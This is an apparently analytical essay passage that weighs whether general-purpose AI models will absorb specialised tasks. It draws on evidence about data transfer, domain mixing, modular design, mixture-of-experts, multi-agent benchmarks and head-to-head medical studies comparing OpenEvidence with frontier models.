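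This answer counters the claim about brains, but it has little bearing on whether general-purpose models will absorb specialised tasks. To replace a crop adviser and a help line, a generalist needs to do well on a finite list of jobs, many of which have a lot in common. It doesn't need to solve every computable problem. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns from. The two sides therefore agree that generality has some limit, but neither argument shows whether river forecasting falls within that limit.

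### Whether the bitter lesson favours generalists

A common argument on the other side comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit more computation eventually win by a large margin. Researchers kept building in their own understanding of a domain, which helped at first but later held back progress. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search defeated world champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human knowledge of the game. Sutton describes similar histories in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

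Goldfeder and colleagues accept this lesson and say it doesn't conflict with their view, because they distinguish knowledge of a domain from focus on it. They argue that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein model, but the model will still benefit from training only on proteins.

This is a fair reading of Sutton. The general methods he describes are search and learning, and the winning systems in his examples were mostly specialised. The chess program that beat Kasparov, for example, could not recognise speech. The essay therefore doesn't directly support the idea that one trained model will do everything, though people often cite it for that.

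AlphaFold owed part of its success to an architecture designed for proteins, the sort of built-in knowledge that Sutton expects more computing to make unnecessary. If he is right, specialised architectures will give only a temporary advantage, and only specialised data and objectives will give a lasting one. Also, if computing matters most, developers who can afford more of it have the advantage. The developer of a general-purpose model can spread the cost across industries, so its model may receive more computing for each domain than any specialist in that domain could afford. Sutton's bitter lesson would then favour general-purpose models absorbing specialised tasks for economic reasons, though he wrote only about methods.

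### Positive and negative transfer

Researchers can measure interference, the third premise. During training, each example changes the weights slightly. When two tasks share structure, a change that reduces errors on one tends to reduce errors on the other, which is called positive transfer. Negative transfer occurs when the tasks require different values for the same weights, so that improving on one undoes progress on the other.

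Which effect is larger depends partly on how much data there is. Suppose two crops need amounts of water that differ by 2 mm a week, and a typical field measurement is off by 10 mm. An adviser can average the measurements for each crop separately or pool them into one average for both. With n measurements per crop, the expected squared error is 100/n for separate averages and 50/n + 1 for the pooled average. Pooling halves the squared random error because it doubles the data, but it also makes the estimate wrong by 1 mm on average for each crop.

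| Measurements per crop | Squared error, separate averages | Squared error, pooled average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Pooling helps with 10 measurements and hurts with 200. It hurts only because one number has to serve both crops. A model with room for a second number could learn both what the crops share and how they differ, as long as its input identified the crop. In principle, larger models should therefore show less negative transfer.

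*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) expresses the benefit of data from other domains as "effective data", the amount of a domain's own data that would help as much. For a quantity D of outside data, this is k × D^α, where k and α depend on the model and on how different the domains are. With invented values of k = 1 and α = 0.5, a million outside examples would be worth 1,000 local ones. That would triple the effective data of a domain with 500 examples, but add only 0.1% to a domain with a million. When k is positive, the formula can only describe a benefit, so it cannot predict negative transfer.

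### What happens when developers mix domains

*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurements. It covers 52 open-weight language models, with 70 million to 20 billion weights, and sorts their training data into eight domains, such as code, mathematics, books and law. Standard formulas predict a model's error from its size and its total amount of data, as if all text were equally useful. The paper instead lets each domain speed up or slow down the fall in error on each of 11 benchmarks.

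This made a large difference for programming. On the coding test HumanEval, the standard formula explained 41% of the variation between models, and the new one explained 92%. Code and mathematics both sped up learning on the test, with a larger estimated effect for mathematics. In one collection of training data, removing the code lowered the exponent that describes how fast error falls as data grows from 0.45 to 0.18. Ten times as much data removes about 65% of the error that more data can remove at the higher exponent, and about 34% at the lower one.

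Books and encyclopedias interfered with coding in the narrow sense that they reduced errors more slowly than the formula's baseline rate. They did not necessarily make the models worse programmers. If the amount of training is fixed, every book takes the place of something more useful for coding, but a developer who can train on more data can add code and keep the books.

Hamidieh and colleagues describe their estimates as associations, because the models differ in other ways and their mixtures cover only a few of the possible combinations. As a partial check, they trained new models on the mixtures their formula rated best and worst, and the models ranked as predicted. They also found that some benefits appear only when two domains are combined, most strongly when code is combined with science or mathematics.

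*TiKMiX* (2025), by contrast, found that the effects of mixing add up almost linearly. It tested 254 variations on one recipe, changing each domain's share by at most a factor of two. The two results are probably compatible, because small changes to a recipe often have roughly additive effects even when removing a whole domain does not.

No mixture of training data suits every domain. *Chameleon* (2025) tested four methods for choosing the proportions of seven domains, and each method beat an even mix on only three or four of them. On scientific papers, one method raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.30 to 10.61. But a model trained on a single domain can do poorly on others. In *PreDiff-LM* (2026), a small model trained only on Wikipedia articles had a perplexity of 28.7 on Wikipedia, 62.8 on news, 95.1 on books and 142.5 on code. Part of that gap may exist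 because some kinds of text are harder for any model to predict.

The developers of a general-purpose model must decide which errors to reduce first, and a minor crop is unlikely to influence that decision much. That leaves room for a specialist to train the model further on a different mixture of data. But all of these experiments mixed only text, including code, so they provide no evidence on whether learning from novels and legal opinions helps or harms a model that must also interpret water pressure readings.

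### A theorem in favour of generalists

In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) proves a result about which situations a model can tell apart. The result appears to favour absorption. For example, a plant may wilt because the soil is dry or because its roots are rotting. A model that only forecasts the size of the harvest might safely treat the two cases alike if both cut the harvest equally, but a model that advises on watering must distinguish them, since more water would make the rot worse.

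Some prediction error is unavoidable because the world is partly random. Dalla Riva uses "excess loss" for the additional error that comes from treating different situations as the same. The theorem has two parts:

- If a generalist has no excess loss on an even mixture of tasks, it has none on any individual task, so no specialist can beat it, even on the specialist's own task.
- If a specialist fails to distinguish two situations that matter for some other task, it has excess loss on that task. A generalist with no excess loss will therefore beat it on any workload that includes the missed distinction.

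The first part holds because excess loss is never negative, so its average can be zero only if it is zero on every task.

This conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption of no excess loss. An average excess as small as 0.01 over 100 tasks could come from an excess of 1 on a single task and none on the other 99. If that task is diagnosing wilted plants, a specialist could easily beat the generalist at it. Dalla Riva also proves that the assumption fails whenever a class of models is too limited to make every distinction in its training data. In that case, the finite-capacity premise of Goldfeder and colleagues applies again.

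Nobody can check the assumption directly for a frontier model, because that would require knowing how much of its error is unavoidable. Dalla Riva's experiments used tiny models and small collections of text, for which exact calculations are possible. The theorem also compares models that make the best possible use of the distinctions they have, which real models may not do. Even a perfect generalist would only match a perfect specialist on the specialist's task, so a buyer with one task would choose between them on price.

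### Data that are not on the web

Dalla Riva's framework also shows that text alone can't teach a model to distinguish two situations that produce identical text. If the trained model responds to both in the same way whatever the prompt, better instructions won't help, but new kinds of training data can. In one experiment, Dalla Riva trained small models on program code with its brackets deleted, and they could not tell correctly bracketed code from scrambled code. When 10% of the code kept its brackets, the models' score for telling them apart rose from about zero to 0.46, more than half of the 0.78 they reached when all the code kept its brackets.

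Firms in each domain often have data that general-purpose developers lack, such as the treatment records in Vipra and Korinek's example. How far this favours specialised systems depends on why those developers lack the data.

General-purpose models are more likely to absorb a task when the relevant text is public. If a crop manual is on the web, a general-purpose model may well have learned from it already, along with related material on soil and pests. A specialist model can still train on the manual more intensively, but the manual gives it no exclusive information. Its remaining advantages would be lower running costs and a mix of training data suited to the job.

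**Scarce data** make training from scratch difficult. If only 300 field trials of a crop exist, a specialist has no more to train on than anyone else, and borrowing from related crops matters most. This favours a shared base or absorption by a general-purpose model, provided the related crops behave similarly. Scarcity also leaves few trials for testing the advice, so growers may not discover negative transfer until they lose a harvest.

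**Private data** give an advantage to whoever holds them, but not necessarily to a separately designed model. A hospital might include the relevant records when it asks a general-purpose model a question, or use its records to fine-tune an open-weight model. Including the records could be enough when the answer is in a few documents. Fine-tuning is more likely to be necessary when the useful pattern appears only across millions of records. Either way, the hospital can use a base model that somebody else paid to build, so private data support a shared base more than divergence. The hospital would lose its advantage if it licensed its records to the base model's developer. The advantage would last longer where new records arrive constantly and the law or the owner's interests prevent their sale.

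Sensor readings give a stronger reason for specialised training. A repair log might describe two leaks in the same words even though they produced different pressure patterns, and a language model trained only on the logs could not learn the difference. Supplying the readings with each question gives the model new evidence, but it may not have learned to interpret them. In that case, a utility would need a model trained on such readings or a tool that converts them into a diagnosis. This argument applies to models trained only on text. A developer could add readings from thousands of utilities to a general-purpose model's training data. Whether that would work depends on how similar the pipe networks are and whether the utilities would share their readings.

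**Unwritten judgement** is missing from everyone's data. An experienced grower may judge soil by feel, and a care worker may notice that a client is unusually quiet, without either of them recording it. A specialised model has no more access to this knowledge than a general one until somebody collects examples. Local firms are often best placed to collect them because they already have staff on farms or in clients' homes. They could then train their own model, adapt a shared one or sell the data to a general-purpose developer, so collecting the data first doesn't determine whether a specialised or general model will use it.

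## Arguments from modularity: one system or many parts

Even if one model could learn every task at a water utility, engineers might still prefer a modular system, because they can build, test and replace each part on its own. The arguments for modular design are older than modern AI. They don't always favour specialised models, because the parts of an AI system can be separate pieces of software that all run on the same weights.

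### Simon's watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, gave the best-known argument for modularity. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Phone calls keep interrupting them. Tempus adds the parts one at a time, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora makes stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger unit, and joins ten of those units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the group he is working on.

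Suppose each attempt to add a part has a chance p of being interrupted. The average number of attempts needed to add n parts in a row is

((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

Tempus has to add 1,000 parts in a row, while Hora has to add ten in a row 111 times (for 100 small groups, ten larger units and the finished watch).

| Chance of interruption per part | Attempts per watch, Tempus | Attempts per watch, Hora |
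|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 million | 1,174 |

Simon used the last case and estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. The formula gives about 2,000, which hardly weakens his point. The first two rows matter more for AI because they show that modularity adds work. Hora has to join his groups together, so he is slower than Tempus unless interruptions occur more often than about once in 4,800 steps.

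The watchmaker parable fits the maintenance of a neural network better than its training. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so they lose little work if it is interrupted, and training adjusts the weights together instead of adding finished parts. But if a utility used one model for everything, retraining it for a new type of pressure sensor might also change its answers about bills, and staff would have to test both.

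In another of Simon's examples, a safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting. Testing the parts of an AI system separately narrows the search for a fault in the same way. If a modular leak-detection system sends a repair crew to the wrong street, engineers can check the sensor feed, the leak detector and the map in turn. If a single network converts the readings directly into an address, they can check only the address.

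These advantages depend on the parts having little effect on one another. Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. He compared it to a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions within them. Temperatures even out within each room in hours but across the building only in days, so for a short time each room behaves almost independently. A utility's leak detector and help line fit this description because the help line needs only a list of current leaks from the detector.

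### Design rules and the option to replace a part

Baldwin and Clark (2006), in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems*, list three purposes of modularity: keeping complexity manageable, letting people work in parallel, and allowing for an uncertain future. A modular system needs some shared decisions, which they call design rules. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* distinguishes visible modules, which contain these rules, from hidden modules, which designers can change without affecting other modules. At the utility, the format for reporting a leak could be a design rule, and the detector a hidden module. The utility could then replace a purpose-built detector with a general-purpose model, or the reverse, without rewriting its mapping software.

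The value of being able to replace one part of a system separately can be calculated. Suppose engineers redesign two parts, and each new version is equally likely to be one point better or one point worse. If the parts are inseparable, the engineers must accept both new versions or neither. They gain two points a quarter of the time and otherwise gain nothing, an average of half a point. If the parts are modular, the engineers keep whichever new versions are better and gain one point on average. Modularity is therefore worthwhile here if the interface between the parts lowers performance by less than half a point. Modularity would be worth nothing if the engineers already knew how each redesign would turn out.

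Baldwin and Clark's main historical example is IBM's System/360, a family of computers from the 1960s with standard connections between its components. Other firms began selling devices that plugged into IBM's machines. By 1980 more than 200 firms had entered the industry, and 80% of them made components rather than whole computers. In a thought experiment based on System/360, Baldwin and Clark valued a modular design at least 25 times as highly as a comparable integrated one. But this figure depends on how much the outcomes of redesigns vary, and Baldwin later concluded that nobody could estimate this for most technologies.

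If AI followed the same course, standard connections between models and tools would create a market for specialised suppliers. They would also make it easier for a general-purpose model to take over one component at a time, so modularity doesn't clearly favour either outcome.

### When modularity costs performance

Modularity has been more successful in computer chips than in machines such as jet engines. Daniel Whitney, who studies engineering systems, attributes this to the higher power at which such machines operate. Chip designers can choose their modules fairly freely, whereas in high-power machines physical effects either dictate the modules or make small ones unattractive. *Tradeoff between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products* (Hölttä, Suh and de Weck, 2005) adds that a fully modular design may be impossible when a product has to be light or tightly packed.

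In AI, the equivalent drawback is usually lost information, so a narrow interface between parts works well only when little important information has to pass through it. A companion for older people might use one model to transcribe speech and another to write the reply. The text is a convenient interface, but it leaves out a trembling voice or a long pause. A single model that processed the sound directly could respond to both.

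Designers can also divide a system too finely. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* describes a simulation in which too many modules made the system unstable, while too much integration led designers to search less and settle early on inferior designs. Modularity is therefore worthwhile when the parts interact weakly, engineers expect to replace them separately, and the interface loses little of the information the task needs. River forecasting and billing easily meet these conditions, but conversation with a confused person probably doesn't.

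### Drexler's services model

In 2019 Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied similar reasoning to the future of AI as a whole. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, treats general ability as a property of a whole collection of services, such as translation or circuit design. The collection is general because it can develop new services, so it can eventually cover any task people want done without any single component having to be able to do everything. Drexler offered this as an alternative to the view, held by many researchers, that very advanced AI would be a single agent with its own goals.

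Drexler argued that complicated jobs have a structure that any system must reproduce. A single network that designed and built a bridge would still need something like separate surveying, engineering and purchasing, but people could no longer see the divisions. He also argued that narrow tools could automate AI research, so rapid progress would not require an agent that rewrites itself. He both predicted that AI would develop as a collection of such tools and recommended this as a safer way to build it, and the prediction could be wrong even if the recommendation is good.

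Critics doubted that separate services could keep up with an integrated system. Running a company, for example, involves finance, law and personnel at the same time, and passing the work between narrow services loses context. A system that learned broadly might also arrive before anyone had built a service for each task, and could then do most of those tasks itself. Matthew Barnett later objected that separately trained services can't share the cost of training.

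After GPT-4 appeared, Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He accepted that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that general agents would be too complex. He thought the abstract model still fitted, because developers were adapting general models to particular jobs with fine-tuning and prompts. He also expected the best general applications to combine several models.

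Drexler seems to have been largely right that AI systems would fill separate roles, but wrong about whether those systems would share weights. His 2019 account did not include one model working as a legal assistant, a help line and a programmer, though companies do sell these as separate products with limited jobs. The original account predicted something close to divergence. The updated one is harder to test because it is compatible with either a shared base or absorption. If a page of instructions can turn a general-purpose model into a "service", the updated account would still hold even if general-purpose models had absorbed every specialised task.

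### Mixture-of-experts

A general-purpose model can also divide work internally. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through nearly all of the network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with sets of smaller sub-networks, known as experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A typical layer works as follows:

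1. The token arrives as a list of numbers that represents it and its context.
2. A router, which is a small set of trained weights, uses those numbers to calculate a score for each expert.
3. The layer selects the experts with the highest scores and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1.
4. Only the selected experts process the token.
5. The layer combines their outputs according to the shares and passes the result on. The next such layer has its own router and experts.

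Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token, and the layer selects the top two. The usual conversion gives the first expert a share of e²/(e² + e¹), or about 0.73, and the second about 0.27. The layer does not run the other two on this token.

A mixture-of-experts design makes a large model cheaper to run. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released in 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token, so it uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion weights at a time. Part of the economic case for specialised models is that a general model uses computing power on abilities a task doesn't need, and mixture-of-experts reduces that waste.

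Developers don't normally assign each expert a subject such as medicine or law. They train the router and the experts together on the same data. When Mistral's researchers checked which experts handled different kinds of text, they found no obvious division by topic. Many developers also train the router to spread tokens fairly evenly so that every expert is used. This makes it hard for an expert to handle only a rare subject such as crop disease.

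Even if the experts in a mixture-of-experts model were neatly divided by subject, they would not be separate products. A farm-advice company can't buy one expert from a large model and run it alone, because the expert depends on the layers around it. Another firm can't easily supply a better expert either, because there is no published design rule to follow. The developer releases, updates and retires all the experts as one model. Mixture-of-experts shows that dividing up computation can be worthwhile, but it probably helps general-purpose models absorb specialised tasks by reducing the computation needed to cover many subjects.

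### Tests of general and specialised agents

Two tests from 2026 appear to show specialised agents beating general ones. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) introduced General AgentBench, which combines 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. They ran ten models in two settings. In the domain-specific setting, an agent had only the tools for the task's domain. In the general setting, it had the tools for every domain and had to work out which to use.

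All ten models had lower average scores in the general setting. The relative loss ranged from 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and most models lost between about 10% and 30%. GPT-5 had the highest average in both settings but still fell from 60.9 to 47.1, so strong performance did not guarantee robustness. The losses also varied by type of task. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 61.3 to 24.0 on the reasoning tasks but lost nothing on the coding tasks.

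Some agents searched better when they had more tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 45.0 to 56.9 on one set of web tasks. Li and colleagues traced such gains to tools from other domains. In one case, an agent with only web search found superficial information about an AI model, but an agent that queried a model library directly found details. Restricting an agent to the expected tools can therefore remove a better way to find the answer.

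The test measures how much worse an agent performs when given a long list of tools and instructions. It can't show that specialised training is better than general training, because each model had the same weights in both settings. A developer might avoid much of the drop in performance with software that shows the agent only the relevant tools. Letting agents work longer did not reliably help, since their accuracy often rose at first and then levelled off or fell. All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

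In the other test, *Economy of Minds* simulated a market in which specialists kept winning auctions against a generalist. An agent that wins an auction pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act receives the reward for a successful answer. Every agent also pays rent. Bankrupt agents leave the market, while the richest produce modified copies of themselves. The generalist's descendants multiplied briefly around the 11th and 12th of 30 training tasks, then dwindled to one agent. Some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents.

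The market's rules may have influenced this result. Each agent's bid was fixed when it entered, slightly above the highest competing bid, so a generalist could not bid more on questions that suited it. The gains in accuracy were also uncertain. On 20 financial test questions, the specialists scored 60% and a single agent with all the tools scored 45%, a difference of three questions. On mathematics, the specialists' best run scored 57.0% against 51.9% for a single agent, but their runs averaged 43.9%. The specialists in the mathematics test could write only short outputs, which makes their best run more impressive but doesn't make the method reliable.

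Another experiment in *Economy of Minds* is more informative about whether general models will absorb specialised tasks. The task was to arrange the calculations of an image-recognition network on a chip to minimise energy use multiplied by running time. DOSA, a purpose-built optimisation method that uses no language model, averaged 80.2. A single agent running Google's general model Gemma averaged 43.1, and a market of specialised agents running the same model averaged 39.3. Replacing the purpose-built method with a general model cut the average by 46%, and dividing the work among specialised agents cut that lower average by 9%. One engineering task isn't enough to answer the question, but here the general model contributed far more than the division of labour.

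Within each experiment, the market's agents were copies of one model with different instructions and tools. To test whether separate models help, researchers would have to keep the instructions and tools fixed and replace the shared model with a separate model trained for each job. Copies of one model also lack some of the independence that Simon's argument requires. If the model misreads a certain kind of financial table, the agent that extracts the figures and the agent that checks them may make the same mistake.

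### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, extend the argument for many parts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do any task that people routinely do. They propose that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a group of agents with complementary skills, none of which is general on its own. They are concerned partly with safety, because such a group could become generally capable without anyone noticing.

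Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent divides up the work and writes the final summary, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to analyse trends. Together, the agents can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. The researchers expect many such groups because a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, and a specialised model may remain slightly cheaper even if frontier prices fall. Standard protocols that let agents find and use one another's skills would play much the same role as IBM's standard connections.

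The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because its agents differ mainly in their tools and a single agent with all the tools could attempt the whole report. In *Economy of Minds*, a single agent of this kind answered 45% of the financial test questions. Tomašev and colleagues also note that the agents in a patchwork may be copies of one base model, which would make them easier to coordinate. In that case, general ability could appear first in a group of agents even though nearly all of it came from one general-purpose model.

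The hypothesis also depends on individual agents remaining limited. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote their paper, most models could not reliably finish software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. Single agents can now handle much longer tasks, and as they improve, fewer tasks require a group. A patchwork seems most likely where its members have different weights, sensors or private records, because giving one agent more tools would not give it the abilities of all the others.

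## Head-to-head tests on questions and documents

Doctors already use both general-purpose and specialised AI systems, so medicine is a good place to start comparing systems that differ in training, data or sources. In June 2026, two studies of the same specialised product reached opposite conclusions.

### Two medical studies that disagree

OpenEvidence is a language model that answers doctors' questions using medical literature and gives references. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) compared OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with three frontier models. The systems answered 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 500 prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with a marking scheme for each answer. They also answered 100 real queries that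 clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, had typed into the group's own GPT service.

The general-purpose models led on all three tests. The scores for the first two come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the scores for the third, which used real queries, come from the study's published peer reviews.

| System | Exam questions, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Real queries, from 1 to 4 |
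|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Claude's and OpenEvidence's scores on the exam differed by only three questions out of 500. The gap on HealthBench was much larger. Twelve physicians scored answers to the real queries without knowing which system had written each one, and all 12 ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools. Even the AI summary above Google's search results scored 3.27, about the same as the clinical tools.

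The physicians found no significant difference between the systems in harmful advice or invented facts. OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity (2.84), and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its problem was communication rather than knowledge. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the queries. This may have lowered its score, though declining may have been the right response to some of them.

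Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. Then 149 physicians from 36 states compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty.

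The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and quality of sources.

A win difference measures which system's answers physicians preferred, not how many answers were correct. When physicians compared the accuracy of OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5, they preferred OpenEvidence 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, and rated the two about equal in the remaining 40%. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was for quality of sources. But in the main analysis physicians saw the answers without their citations, so they could judge the sources only from what the text said about them.

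### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The studies differed in almost every part of their design.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the real questions | A hospital's GPT service | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians | 12 | 149, matched to questions by specialty |
| Grading | Each answer scored alone | Two answers compared side by side |
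| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Through its website, most recently in February 2026 | Through a direct software connection, in June 2026 |

Each study took its real questions from users of one side's product, and doctors may use different products for different questions. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak (2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*) that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model. If other doctors do the same, each set of questions favoured the product it came from.

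That can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also tested 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 14.1 points. In Vishwanath and colleagues' study, it had trailed every general-purpose model on HealthBench by at least 14 points out of 100. The origin of the questions may account for the smaller lead, but not for the different winners on questions from the same collection.

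New versions of the general-purpose models can't fully explain the conflicting results either, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies and beat OpenEvidence in one but lost to it in the other. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but it has no public version number, so outsiders can't easily tell. The access method could also matter, since Vishwanath and colleagues used OpenEvidence through its website but queried the general-purpose models directly. One of the journal's peer reviewers objected that a website may add hidden instructions or cut answers short. The researchers replied that the clinical tools had no public API.

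Grading is another possible cause. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also found that the general-purpose models won, but it used no physician graders. The same reviewer pointed out that OpenAI had made HealthBench as well as the model that graded the answers and one of the leading models tested. Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the 100 real queries and the 12 physicians. They also replaced the single AI grader with a panel, but its members were the three general-purpose models being tested. The reviewer still thought the physicians' scores should be the main evidence, and that seems right.

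Feng and colleagues asked their three general-purpose models to judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own. Its agreement with the physicians averaged −0.2, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. A panel of all three models did little better, at −0.07. But the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, so using AI judges doesn't by itself explain the reversal. The marking scheme might explain it, because it gives credit for listed points, while a physician comparing two answers can consider anything that seems important.

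Length also affected the grades. In Feng and colleagues' study, every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one 83% of the time. Its poor result may partly reflect brevity, which a busy doctor might welcome. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, so length doesn't explain its lead over them.

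Both studies involved possible conflicts of interest. According to Spichak, OpenEvidence says the NYU researchers asked for access to its model to help build a competing product, and began the study after it refused. The company has called for a retraction, while the researchers stand by their results and say they disclosed their interests properly. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (about 1.2%) finished the survey. Just over half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence still led among physicians without accounts, but by a smaller margin.

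Feng and colleagues' study is probably the better guide to which answers doctors prefer. They used many more graders, matched them to their specialties, and published the questions and answers so that others can check them. But OpenEvidence's role is a serious drawback, and an independent group should repeat the comparison with questions from both services. Neither study measured whether patients did better. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in either study, told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to say that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes.

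Neither study can support divergence in the strong sense, because the clinical tools are also language models, as another peer reviewer noted. Their makers don't disclose the base models. The studies compared language models that a company had adapted for doctors with general-purpose models that had web search. If OpenEvidence's lead is real, it would most naturally support a shared base. The studies can't show whether the advantage comes from OpenEvidence's weights, its medical sources or the way it writes answers.

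### Medical training at the same size

Comparing a medically trained model with its own base model comes closer to isolating the effect of the medical training. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) includes this comparison in a test of 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. The table gives the paper's win rates on the 19 benchmarks with answers that software can check. A model's win rate reflects how often it did better than the others.

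| Base model | Medical version | Win rate, base | Win rate, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

Medical training helped in three of these four pairs. The result for a fifth pair, Ling Flash 2.0 and AntAngelMed, is hard to interpret because the paper gives a gain of 0.035 in one place and 0.002 in another. The Baichuan-M2 result also needs caution because its developers trained it to reason at length before answering, and its base model lacked that training.

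Size made more difference than medical training. Moving from the smaller Gemma to the larger one raised the win rate by 0.140, while medical training added 0.057 to the smaller model and 0.041 to the larger. A newer general-purpose model could also make up for a lack of medical training. Qwen3 30B, a later model about the same size as Baichuan-M2, scored 0.559 with no medical training, slightly more than Baichuan-M2's 0.552.

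Medical training looked better on open-ended tasks, such as working through a diagnosis. Baichuan-M3 scored 0.568 on these tasks, compared with 0.516 for its base model. Baichuan-M3 also beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.500) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.471), but not GPT-5.2 (0.639). AI judges graded the answers, so some of the differences may reflect the judges' preferences.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on medical text. In one task, the models read part of a patient's record and chose the correct definition of a medical term from five options. The general-purpose model got 76.1% right and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. In the other task, the models decided whether a word in a record was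 specialist jargon. Guessing would get 50% right on this task; the general-purpose model got 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%.

In the second task, UltraMedical got 368 examples wrong that the general-purpose model got right, and in 367 of them it had labelled an ordinary use of a word as jargon. It was also more confident in its wrong answers. These errors suggest that fine-tuning biased it towards classifying words as jargon in any medical setting. UltraMedical is one small and fairly old model, and spotting jargon is only a minor part of medicine, but the result shows that a developer should test a fine-tuned model against its base model before assuming it has improved.

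*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared models of very different sizes on 2,756 cases from English- and Chinese-language online medical communities, using marking schemes based on verified physicians' replies. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 39.2%, and the best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 25.6%. Baichuan-M3 beat Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.3%, and was about level with GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, so Yan and colleagues' claim that general-purpose models consistently beat medical ones is too strong. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, graded the answers, which may have helped the GPT models.

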